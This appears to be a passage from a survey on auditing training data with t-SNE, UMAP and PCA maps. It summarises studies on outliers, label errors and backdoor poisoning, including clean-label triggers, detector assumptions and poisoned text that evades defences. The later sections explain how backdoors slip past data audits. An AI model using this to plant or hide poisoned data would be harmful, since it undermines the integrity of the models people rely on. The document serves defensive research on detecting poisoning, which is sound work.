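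They tested the perturbation score on a t-SNE map of CIFAR-10 images mixed with other kinds of images. The map had placed some of the foreign images in the CIFAR-10 clusters. The way t-SNE computes affinities may explain this. If the squared distance from a foreign image is 10,000 to every cat and 10,004 to every dog, and $2\sigma^2=1$, each cat gets $e^4$, or about 55, times as much affinity as each dog. t-SNE then places the image among the cats, although it resembles neither animal.

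The perturbation score detected the absorbed images with an AUROC of 0.75. This helps decide which points on a map to check first, but many foreign images would still rank low.

Both scores also assume that changing one example hardly moves the others. The central point that made two clusters disappear violates this assumption, so an auditor should look for such points before relying on the scores.

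## Auditing a dataset by looking at a map

Despite these distortions, people have found real faults in datasets by looking at maps. Islam and Fleischer (2024), in *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets Using UMAP*, mapped three public collections of X-rays and found images in each that didn't belong.

### Islands of faulty X-rays

Islam and Fleischer ran every X-ray through DenseNet-121, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and represented each X-ray by the values just before the classification step. They then drew a UMAP map of each collection and looked at the images in the small islands around the main clusters.

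The first collection, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and should contain only frontal views. The map had two large clusters, one for each direction of the X-ray beam (back to front and front to back). One island consisted of side views, of which Islam and Fleischer found 92 in total. A bulge on the edge of one large cluster held X-rays with dark borders. Most of the islands were harmless because each contained repeated X-rays of a single patient.

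CheXpert, the second collection, legitimately includes side views, which formed a large cluster of their own. Four of the isolated clusters on its map contained damaged images.

| Fault | Images |
|---|---|
| Block-shaped artifacts | 107 |
| Vertical artifacts | 88 |
| Block-shaped artifacts and a wrong brightness range | 53 |
| Nothing but noise | 19 |

Together these make up 267 of 223,414 X-rays, or 0.12%, so someone checking images at random would need to view more than 800 on average to find one. Another island, close to the side views, held rotated X-rays.

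The third collection, MURA, has 36,808 training X-rays of arms and shoulders, labelled by body part. A map of all of them showed no separate clusters of damaged images. Islam and Fleischer therefore took the 5,106 X-rays labelled "finger", added 100 chest X-rays from CheXpert, and drew a new map. The added images formed a cluster that also contained two of the "finger" images. These two were chest X-rays from the same patient.

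They also mapped the "finger" and "shoulder" images together. Three legs labelled "shoulder" appeared among the fingers. The same two chest X-rays appeared among the shoulders, along with two "finger" images that were just noise or not X-rays. These two "finger" images belonged to one patient, and checking that patient's other files turned up two more faulty images, one of them an X-ray of keys.

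Islam and Fleischer did not measure recall. Nobody checked the images outside the islands, so the 92 side views could be nearly all of those in ChestX-ray14 or only a small fraction.

### The same images with other networks and methods

To test how much the choice of network matters, Islam and Fleischer followed the 88 images with vertical artifacts. These images stayed mostly together when the network was a DenseNet-121 or a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When they trained the same architectures to recognise diseases in ChestX-ray14, the 88 images scattered through the main cluster, and most other islands disappeared too. Changing the disease labels and the training loss made no difference, and a public chest X-ray model gave the same result.

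A network that learns to recognise diseases probably learns to ignore artifacts unrelated to disease. However, SelfClean's own network, which was trained on the audited data but without labels, was much better than an ImageNet network at finding X-rays among everyday photographs.

Islam and Fleischer then kept the ImageNet representations but replaced UMAP with other methods. The 88 images scattered under PCA, t-SNE, and two newer methods, TriMap and PaCMAP, which try to keep more of the overall layout. They also scattered under a version of t-SNE with four times the usual attraction between neighbours, which makes its maps look more like UMAP's.

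Islam and Fleischer conclude that UMAP works better than the other methods, but their comparison favours UMAP. They followed only one group, which they had found with UMAP. If t-SNE had shown another group that UMAP hid, this test could not have revealed it.

### Why similar errors form islands and solitary ones don't

These results seem to contradict those of Bergam and colleagues, who found that a PCA plot separated most fraudulent records from regular ones, while t-SNE mixed the two. Much of the difference probably comes from how many bad examples there are and how closely they resemble one another.

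Islam and Fleischer used *k* = 10 for CheXpert, so each of the 88 images could have all ten of its neighbour links inside the group. If few ordinary X-rays link to the group either, almost nothing pulls it towards them, and it forms an island. An X-ray with a unique fault has all ten of its links to ordinary images, which pull it in however far away they are.

A group can form an island with *k* or fewer members, because links to distant neighbours can be weak. For ChestX-ray14, *k* was 50, and 47 images (46 from one patient and one from another) formed an island.

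PCA depends on the variance that a group adds, not on these links. The fraudulent records made up 1% of their dataset, so Tran and colleagues' condition requires a shift of about 25σ. The 88 X-rays made up 0.04% of CheXpert, so they would need a shift of about 123σ.

It is less clear why t-SNE scattered the 88 images, since the group is larger than the perplexities people commonly use. Islam and Fleischer point out that t-SNE spreads its clusters out and leaves little room for islands between them, but the version of t-SNE with extra attraction left more room and still scattered the images.

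The links also explain why adding chest X-rays worked. With only two chest X-rays among thousands of finger X-rays, each can link to just one other chest X-ray, so at least nine of its ten links must go to finger X-rays. With 100 more chest X-rays on the map, all ten can go to chest X-rays.

Label errors can form islands too, if they are alike. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which presents a tool for looking inside image classifiers, plots 50 ImageNet images labelled "tiger cat", a kind of striped house cat. The points split into two clusters, one of which consists of tigers.

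Mapping one class at a time could help find systematic errors, which votes among neighbours miss. Hairless cats all labelled "dog" may still form a separate cluster on a map of the "dog" class. A harmless group, such as a rare breed of dog, may also form one, so someone has to look at the pictures to tell which it is.

### Correcting labels on a map

Xiang, Ye and colleagues, in *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data*, built a tool called DataDebugger that combines t-SNE maps with automatic label correction. It works as follows:

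1. The tool arranges the dataset in levels, each a sample of about a quarter of the level below. It draws a t-SNE map of the top level, coloured by label.
2. The user selects a region to see in more detail. The tool adds the images from the level below and redraws the map, keeping the layout as stable as possible.
3. The user looks at some of the images, corrects any wrong labels and marks the results as trusted.
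4. An algorithm changes other labels so that a classifier trained on them predicts the trusted labels correctly, while changing as few as it can. The user then looks at the new map and repeats the process.

A plain random sample would leave many suspicious images off the top level. DataDebugger therefore selects image *i* with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\rho_i}+\pi_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the density of the data around the image and $\pi_i$ is the share of its neighbours with a different label. This favours images in sparse regions and images that disagree with their neighbours.

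Xiang and colleagues tested the sampling on 10,000 MNIST digits and 10,000 photographs of clothes, keeping 3,000 of each. They counted an image as suspicious if more than half of its neighbours had a different label. After sampling and projection, 38% of the suspicious digits and 32% of the suspicious clothes still looked suspicious on the map, compared with 25% and 22% for random sampling, so even the better method hid most of them at this level. t-SNE distorted the positions of images within their classes far more than sampling did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average change for the digits was 0.45 from t-SNE and 0.014 from sampling.

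A machine-learning expert then used DataDebugger on 37,497 photographs of clothes in 14 classes. Only 61.7% of the photographs had the right label. For comparison, the expert also checked the same number of images that the tool chose automatically, without using the map. The table shows the share of correct labels in the whole dataset after each round.

| Images checked so far | With the map | Without the map |
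|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 69.1% | 68.9% |
| 189 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| 229 | 74.2% | 71.2% |
| 306 | 75.0% | 72.4% |

The results were nearly equal in the first round because the tool recommended the images in both versions. The map helped later, when the expert could choose where to look. The expert corrected fewer labels by hand with the map (104, compared with 127 without it), which suggests that the map helped mainly in choosing images whose labels were useful for correcting others.

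The map showed, for instance, that the first round of automatic correction had wrongly relabeled a group of jackets as down coats. The expert had checked no images in that region, so labels had spread into it from the surrounding area. The expert also found a separate group of "vests" that were really down coats, the kind of systematic error that forms islands.

Most of the improvement didn't depend on the map, however. Checking 306 images raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points without it and by 13.3 with it. Only one expert took part, and that expert already knew the data, so the 2.6-point difference could also be due to chance. A quarter of the labels were still wrong at the end.

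### Checking the map itself

*t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) is a tool that shows where a t-SNE map is unreliable. It first draws 500 maps with different settings and sorts them into 25 groups by similarity. The user then sees one map from each group, which makes it easier to notice a cluster that depends on one setting.

On the chosen map, t-viSNE colours each point by the density of the data around it, calculated from the width $\sigma_i$ that t-SNE gave the example. The size of a point shows how badly t-SNE reproduced that example's affinities. The user can also select a group of points and see how well the map has kept their neighbours. If $M_k(i)$ is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of example *i* on the map and $D_k(i)$ is the set in the data, the score for *n* selected points is

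$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{|M_k(i)\cap D_k(i)|}{|M_k(i)\cup D_k(i)|}.$$

If six of ten neighbours are the same, a point contributes 6/14, or 0.43.

These checks could still miss a presentation slide that lies far from a set of photographs, because neither its σ nor the neighbour score necessarily reflects that distance. Another view in t-viSNE, a grid that compares the distance between every pair of examples in the data with their distance on the map, might reveal it. Each set of distances is scaled so that the longest is 1. If the slide is 100 units from photographs that are only a few units apart, nearly all pairs fall into the lowest tenth of the data scale. The auditor would then know that the data contains something extreme, but would still have to find it.

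Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared t-viSNE with Google's Embedding Projector, a general tool for viewing such maps. Two separate groups of 14 people each used one of the tools to answer questions about 699 breast cancer cases. The groups took about the same time overall, but users rated t-viSNE an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the Embedding Projector.

One task was to decide which of two clusters was denser in the data. The benign cases were denser, although they looked more spread out on the map. Most users of t-viSNE answered correctly, while most of the other group chose the wrong cluster. None of the tasks involved looking for wrong labels, so it is unknown whether t-viSNE would help people find more of them. The tool also doesn't address the false clusters that t-SNE can produce from random data.

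### How well people read maps

Only one controlled experiment seems to have tested whether people can recognise outliers and label errors on a map. In *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2017) showed 24 data analysts maps of eight small datasets, made with two methods older than t-SNE and UMAP. In some tasks, the analysts judged whether a highlighted point was an outlier or had the wrong label. They answered first from the plain map and later from a version coloured by true distance from whichever point was under the mouse pointer.

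With the colours, the analysts were 16% more accurate at judging outliers and wrong labels. On questions the researchers had classed as difficult, mostly because of false or missing neighbours, they were 30% to 38% more accurate. They also took about twice as long. When counting the clusters on a map, they did no better with the colours and took three times as long.

The analysts' confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, and they were no more confident with the colours than without them. An auditor's certainty about a point on a plain map is therefore poor evidence that the auditor is right.

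The experiment may overstate the benefit of the colours. The analysts always saw the plain map first, so they had more practice by the time they saw the coloured one. Heulot and colleagues also chose datasets in which the true distances separated the classes well, which isn't the case in every audit. And because they highlighted the points in question, the experiment doesn't show how many errors people would find on their own.

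Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* that people tend to prefer eye-catching maps to more faithful ones. The bias was stronger when colours showed the labels and when people had less time to look. Auditors searching for label errors usually colour the map by label, so they may be especially prone to this bias.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that used such maps for data analysis. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31, and 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Many used t-SNE or UMAP to judge distances between clusters or their density, which neither method shows reliably. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) cites a public example of this kind of mistake. A project to sequence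 the genomes of a million Americans was criticised for a UMAP map coloured by self-reported race, because the map's neat clusters came from the method.

Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding outliers, which seems to conflict with Bergam and colleagues' results. Their main evidence is *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021), in which people did best with these two methods when identifying clusters and deciding which points belonged to them. This is good evidence that the methods help people find clusters of similar errors. But none of the paper's four experiments tested whether people could find isolated, distant points, which the maps tend to place among other points.

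*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* notes that user studies of these maps are rare and that larger ones with specific goals are needed. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many bad examples people find with a map and how many they miss.

### A procedure for an audit

The following procedure uses a map to find candidate groups, then checks them by other means. The example is a class of 10,000 photographs labelled "dog" in a dataset of 100,000.

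1. **Draw several maps.** Use UMAP with at least two values of *k*, such as 10 and 50, and five random seeds for each. Repeat this with representations from a second network, since the damaged X-rays disappeared when the network changed. Note which islands keep appearing. Even a stable island isn't proof, because *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* warns that some maps reproduce noise very consistently. To check for this, shuffle each column of the representations separately and draw the map again. If islands of the same size appear, the originals may be noise too.

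2. **Compare with PCA.** Plot the first few components and list the examples with the largest reconstruction errors. This can reveal solitary outliers that UMAP has absorbed. PCA can easily miss an island of 60 photographs, so don't dismiss one that appears only on the UMAP maps.

3. **Measure each island in the full representation.** Find the ten nearest neighbours of every member. If most of them are outside the island, the map has invented the group. If most are inside, that alone proves little, because UMAP built the island from these same links. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) criticises a similar practice, "double-dipping", in which analysts reuse data from a projection in a statistical test. It helps to compare the distance from each member to the nearest photograph outside the island with its distance to the nearest one inside,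 and to repeat this with the second network.

4. **Look at the photographs.** Open about 20 from each remaining island, along with some of their nearest neighbours outside it. If an island holds real errors, check other files from the same source, as Islam and Fleischer did with the patient whose files included the keys.

5. **Add known bad examples.** To look for cats among the dogs, add 100 pictures of cats, redraw the map and inspect any "dogs" that land among them. Then start again with only two or three added cats. If these disappear among the dogs, the map can't be relied on to show rare errors of this kind. Remove all the added pictures afterwards.

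6. **Inspect a random sample of what is left.** This is the only step that shows how much the audit has missed. Automatic label checks can't replace it because, as Larson and Leach point out, they learn from the labels under audit.

After the auditor has gone through all ten classes, the last step is to estimate how many errors the audit missed. Suppose reviewers have checked 2,000 flagged photographs and found 600 bad ones. They then check 1,000 random photographs from the other 98,000 and find 10 bad ones, or 1%. This suggests that the audit missed about 980, so its recall is 600/1,580, or 38%. The estimate is very uncertain because the sample contained only 10 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 470 to 1,790, which puts recall between 25% and 56%.

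Reviewers also make mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrects for them by including images whose labels are known to be right or wrong. If a reviewer rejects a fraction $f_w$ of the correct labels and accepts a fraction $f_c$ of the wrong ones, the true error rate is

$$p=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-f_w}{1-f_w-f_c},$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of labels that the reviewer called wrong. The annotator in that study rejected none of the correct labels but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. With a reviewer like that, the 1% in the example becomes 1.4%, and the number of missed errors rises from 980 to about 1,380. The estimated recall stays at 38% if the reviewer overlooks the same share of errors among the flagged photographs.

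A random sample is much less informative about very rare faults. If reviewers looked at 1,000 CheXpert images from outside the islands and found nothing wrong, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty images would be about 0.3%. That limit would allow for about 670 more faulty X-rays, two and a half times as many as the 267 damaged ones the map revealed.

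## Why outliers may be valid and bad examples may look normal

The procedure above depends on reviewers recognising bad examples, but they would have no reason to reject a photograph of a cat in a hat labelled "cat". In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used such pictures to create a backdoor. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left all the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on the resulting dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

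### A planted pattern can match a natural one

Some triggers occur naturally in training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that these would count as backdoors by most definitions, although nobody has tampered with either dataset.

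A dataset can show that hats go with the label "cat", but not whether an attacker created that pattern. Suppose two datasets are identical, but in the first, people happened to photograph some cats wearing hats, and in the second, an attacker supplied those same pictures. Because a detector uses only the dataset, it must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one of them.

PCA has the same limit because the variance a group adds depends on its size and how far it is shifted from the rest of the data, not on whether it contains poisoned samples or a rare breed of dog.

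Real attacks can still be detected, since most triggers look nothing like a hat on a cat, but every detector needs some assumption about the clean data or the attack. Robust statistics usually assumes a shape for the clean data. For example, the guarantee for SPECTRE's covariance estimate requires the clean data to be Gaussian, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, studied detectors that know the exact distribution of clean examples and only have to decide whether a training set contains a backdoor. They proved that if the number of possible examples is infinite, every such detector does no better than guessing for some combination of clean data and attack. This holds even when the clean and poisoned distributions hardly overlap.

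For example, suppose all possible examples are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws only from a secret 1% of them. Each poisoned example could also have been a clean one, so the data can't reveal the secret set until examples start to repeat. For greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, the bound that Pichler and colleagues derive would require about 10⁹⁴³ training images for an error rate of 10% to be possible.

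Real images are far from equally likely, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific scenarios. They rule out only a detector that works against every attack on every kind of data. They also criticise nearly all published defences for not reporting a false alarm rate on clean models.

### What existing detectors assume

Tran and colleagues' PCA filter, activation clustering and SPECTRE all assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in a network's representations. This assumption can fail by accident with subtle triggers or small groups, as it did with the insecure code that had no trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows a defence relies on this separation can also remove it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned text that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, including these three.

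Other defences assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which isn't true when the trigger is a hat. A method by Jin and colleagues assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help a model on clean inputs. That is reasonable when a picture of a truck is labelled "deer", but can fail when the label fits the picture.

Certified defences guarantee that a limited number of bad examples can't change the result. They train separate networks on different parts of the dataset, so each bad example affects only a few of them. This assumes that the features that matter in the clean data appear in many examples. Many useful features are rare, however, so these methods lose accuracy and can certify protection only against small numbers of poisoned samples.

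In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that some defences assume poisoned samples are hard to learn, while others assume they are easy to learn. They argue that the second assumption fails in realistic attacks with only a few poisoned samples, because the network then has few examples from which to learn the trigger.

### The backdoor as the strongest feature

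Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's success, namely that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature φ here is anything an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output of a model on an example with the feature, when the model has trained on exactly *k* other examples that have it. (The output is the margin by which the model favours the recorded label.) The strength of the feature is

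$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k),$$

the gain from one more training example with the feature.

For a backdoor to work, the output must be low when there are no poisoned samples (*k* = 0) and high when all of them are present, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted backdoor, it would make a better backdoor, and there would be no reason to flag the planted one first.

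Measuring strength directly would require knowing which examples have the feature. The method therefore uses datamodels, which approximate a network's output on example *z* by adding up one weight $w_{z,i}$ for each training example *i* used. For a set *V* of *p* examples out of *n*, the estimated strength of whatever they share is

$$\hat s(V)=\frac1p\sum_{z\in V}\left(\frac1p\sum_{i\in V}w_{z,i}-\frac1{n-p}\sum_{i\notin V}w_{z,i}\right).$$

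This value is large if training on members of *V* raises the output on other members much more than training on outside examples does. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the set with the highest value is exactly the poisoned set if the datamodels are accurate and the backdoor is stronger than every other feature of the same size by a wide enough margin.

Finding that set is NP-hard, and the auditor doesn't know *p*. The algorithm tries several sizes. For each size, it starts from 1,000 random sets and keeps swapping one example in and another out as long as the total improves. Examples that often end up in the final sets get high scores, and the auditor removes the 10% with the highest scores.

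The tests covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the retrained network correctly classified test images that carried the trigger. An undefended network correctly classified about 87% of test images without a trigger.

| Attack and share of data poisoned | No defence | PCA filter | Jin and colleagues | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong label, 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
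| 2. Wrong label, 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 3. Wrong label, 1.5% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4. Wrong label, 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| 5. Clean label, 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 6. Clean label, 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 7. Simpler clean label, 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| 8. Simpler clean label, 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

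The new method was the only one that worked in all eight. Jin and colleagues' method did slightly better in the first six rows, so the new method's advantage comes from the last two, mainly the final one. Accuracy on images without a trigger fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. With 1.5% poison, at least 85% of the images removed were clean.

In the second attack, the assumption at first failed. Khaddaj and colleagues fitted the datamodels to networks trained on random halves of the data. Each half already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero. Using 30% of the data instead of 50% raised the AUROC of the strength estimate from 0.61 to 0.99. But they diagnosed the failure by checking against the true list of poisoned images, which an auditor doesn't have.

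The method also takes far too much compute for a first-pass audit, since each experiment involved training 100,000 networks. And it removes its 10% of examples even if the dataset is clean, when it would presumably select those with the strongest natural feature. One of Khaddaj and colleagues' examples of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, because accuracy on that breed improves quickly with each added picture.

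### Rare examples that a model needs

A patient with an unusual anatomy, a recording in a dialect with few speakers and a photograph from an old camera can all lie as far from the bulk of the data as a planted example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured what such examples contribute. They scored how far a network has to memorise example *i*:

$$\text{mem}(i)=P(\text{recorded label}\mid\text{trained with }i)-P(\text{recorded label}\mid\text{trained without }i).$$

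To estimate this for CIFAR-100, they trained 4,000 networks on random selections of 70% of the data. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled examples. Networks trained without such an image often predict a label other than the one given, which is also how confident learning recognises a label error.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorised training images that clearly improved accuracy on a particular test image. They found 1,015 such pairs, covering 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the dataset, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

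Part of this loss comes from near duplicates shared between the training and test data, which an auditor may want to remove anyway, but these account for fewer than a fifth of the pairs. In most of the other pairs, the two images look alike but come from different sets of photographs.

Feldman and Zhang also found that a fully trained network places memorised examples close to the rest of their class, so an outlier search on that network would fail to flag many of the useful rare images along with the mislabelled ones.

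### What removing them costs

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested what happens to rare groups when a defence removes outliers. They used EPIc, which repeatedly drops training examples whose gradients are isolated from the others. In one test, a network had to sort about 16,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA into blond and not blond. Blond men were the rarest group, and 1% of the training images were poisoned.

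EPIc removed blond men at about the same rate as poisoned images. Accuracy on the worst-classified group was 40.5%, but it was 54.8% when the researchers stopped EPIc from removing any blond men. The attack failed in both cases, with success rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, so removing the blond men added almost no protection. Overall accuracy was 94.0% with the removals and 93.9% without them, so an auditor who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the loss in the worst-classified group.

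The loss on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds, was smaller, at 3 to 7 percentage points depending on the attack. Each test had three runs, so differences of that size could be due to chance. EPIc uses gradients, not projected representations, so its results apply only indirectly to PCA or maps.

Another of their experiments used GEORGE, a method meant to help rare groups by clustering a network's representations and giving the small clusters more weight in training. On Waterbirds, the smallest cluster contained 93.4% of the rarest birds, but also 98.5% of the poisoned images. Attack success rose to 15.8%, compared with 0.4% when the researchers kept the poisoned images out of the examples given more weight. Activation clustering, which also clusters representations, would delete a small cluster like this one, including most of the rarest birds.

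Whether an outlier filter removes valid examples depends heavily on how strict it is. *Sliced-Wasserstein Distance-based Data Selection* (2025) demonstrates this on artificial data with a large group, a small group and a few true outliers. One threshold removed only the outliers, while a stricter one also removed the whole small group. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested an outlier filter meant to protect privacy and found that its uneven effect on minority groups was mild if the groups were large enough or the filter removed few examples.

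Removing outliers doesn't always harm minority groups. In *Picket* (2020), a filter for tabular data kept clean records from minority and majority groups at rates that differed by less than 5 percentage points for most attributes. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) reports that removing outliers improved accuracy on the worst group in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Few of the outliers belonged to that group, which may explain why removing them didn't harm it.

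The largest study of automatic cleaning, *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* by Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, evaluated 26,400 models on five datasets about people. Repairing outliers lowered accuracy in 48% of the configurations and raised it in 22%. It widened the gap in recall between advantaged and disadvantaged groups in 49% and narrowed it in 4%. The repairs replaced unusual values with typical ones and didn't delete any records, so deletion might have had a different effect.

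Flipping suspected wrong labels worked better in the same study. It raised accuracy in 13 of 21 configurations and narrowed the recall gap in 17, but it often widened the precision gap. The error detectors did not consistently flag more records from disadvantaged groups, so counting flags per group would not have predicted the harm.

### Why flagged examples need review before deletion

Suppose a class of 10,000 X-rays includes 50 damaged images and 100 valid ones from an old type of scanner. A filter that removes 90% of each group deletes 45 damaged images and 90 valid ones, leaving only ten from the old scanner. If 1% of the test images come from that scanner, the model could get all of them wrong and overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point.

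A reviewer can usually tell a damaged X-ray from an unusual one within seconds. The reviewer can also look for what the flagged examples have in common, such as a hospital, scanner or region, and check how much of each group the filter would remove. If the reviewer is still unsure, training with and without the flagged group and measuring accuracy separately on that group shows how deletion would affect it. If the group is valid but the model handles it badly, collecting more examples of it is better than deleting it.

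Review doesn't catch the cats in hats, because each picture looks fine and has the right label. The useful evidence is outside the pictures. For example, forty such photographs that one new account uploaded in the same week are more suspicious than forty from different sources over ten years.

### Why auditors still use projection

The main reply to these objections is that projection takes little compute. The PCA filter requires one trained network and a few seconds of linear algebra for each class, and against two of the clean-label attacks in the table it protected the model about as well as the method that required 100,000 networks. Draganov and colleagues also point out that a data audit comes before the compute-intensive final training run.

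Most bad data, such as a cat mislabelled by an annotator or an X-ray damaged by a scanner, isn't designed to evade a neighbour check or a map. Draganov and colleagues also confirmed that simple checks of the data stop standard poisoning attacks, so an attacker at least has to put in more effort.

Against informed attackers, they recommend combining records of where data came from with audits of the whole dataset and tests of the trained model. Auditors can use the tests to follow up on what they find in the data. For example, if they find an odd group of cats in hats, they can add hats to pictures of dogs and see whether the trained classifier calls them cats. Testing without such a lead is less reliable. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, general audits of the trained models only sometimes revealed an attack, and they did worse when the planted behaviour depended on a trigger.
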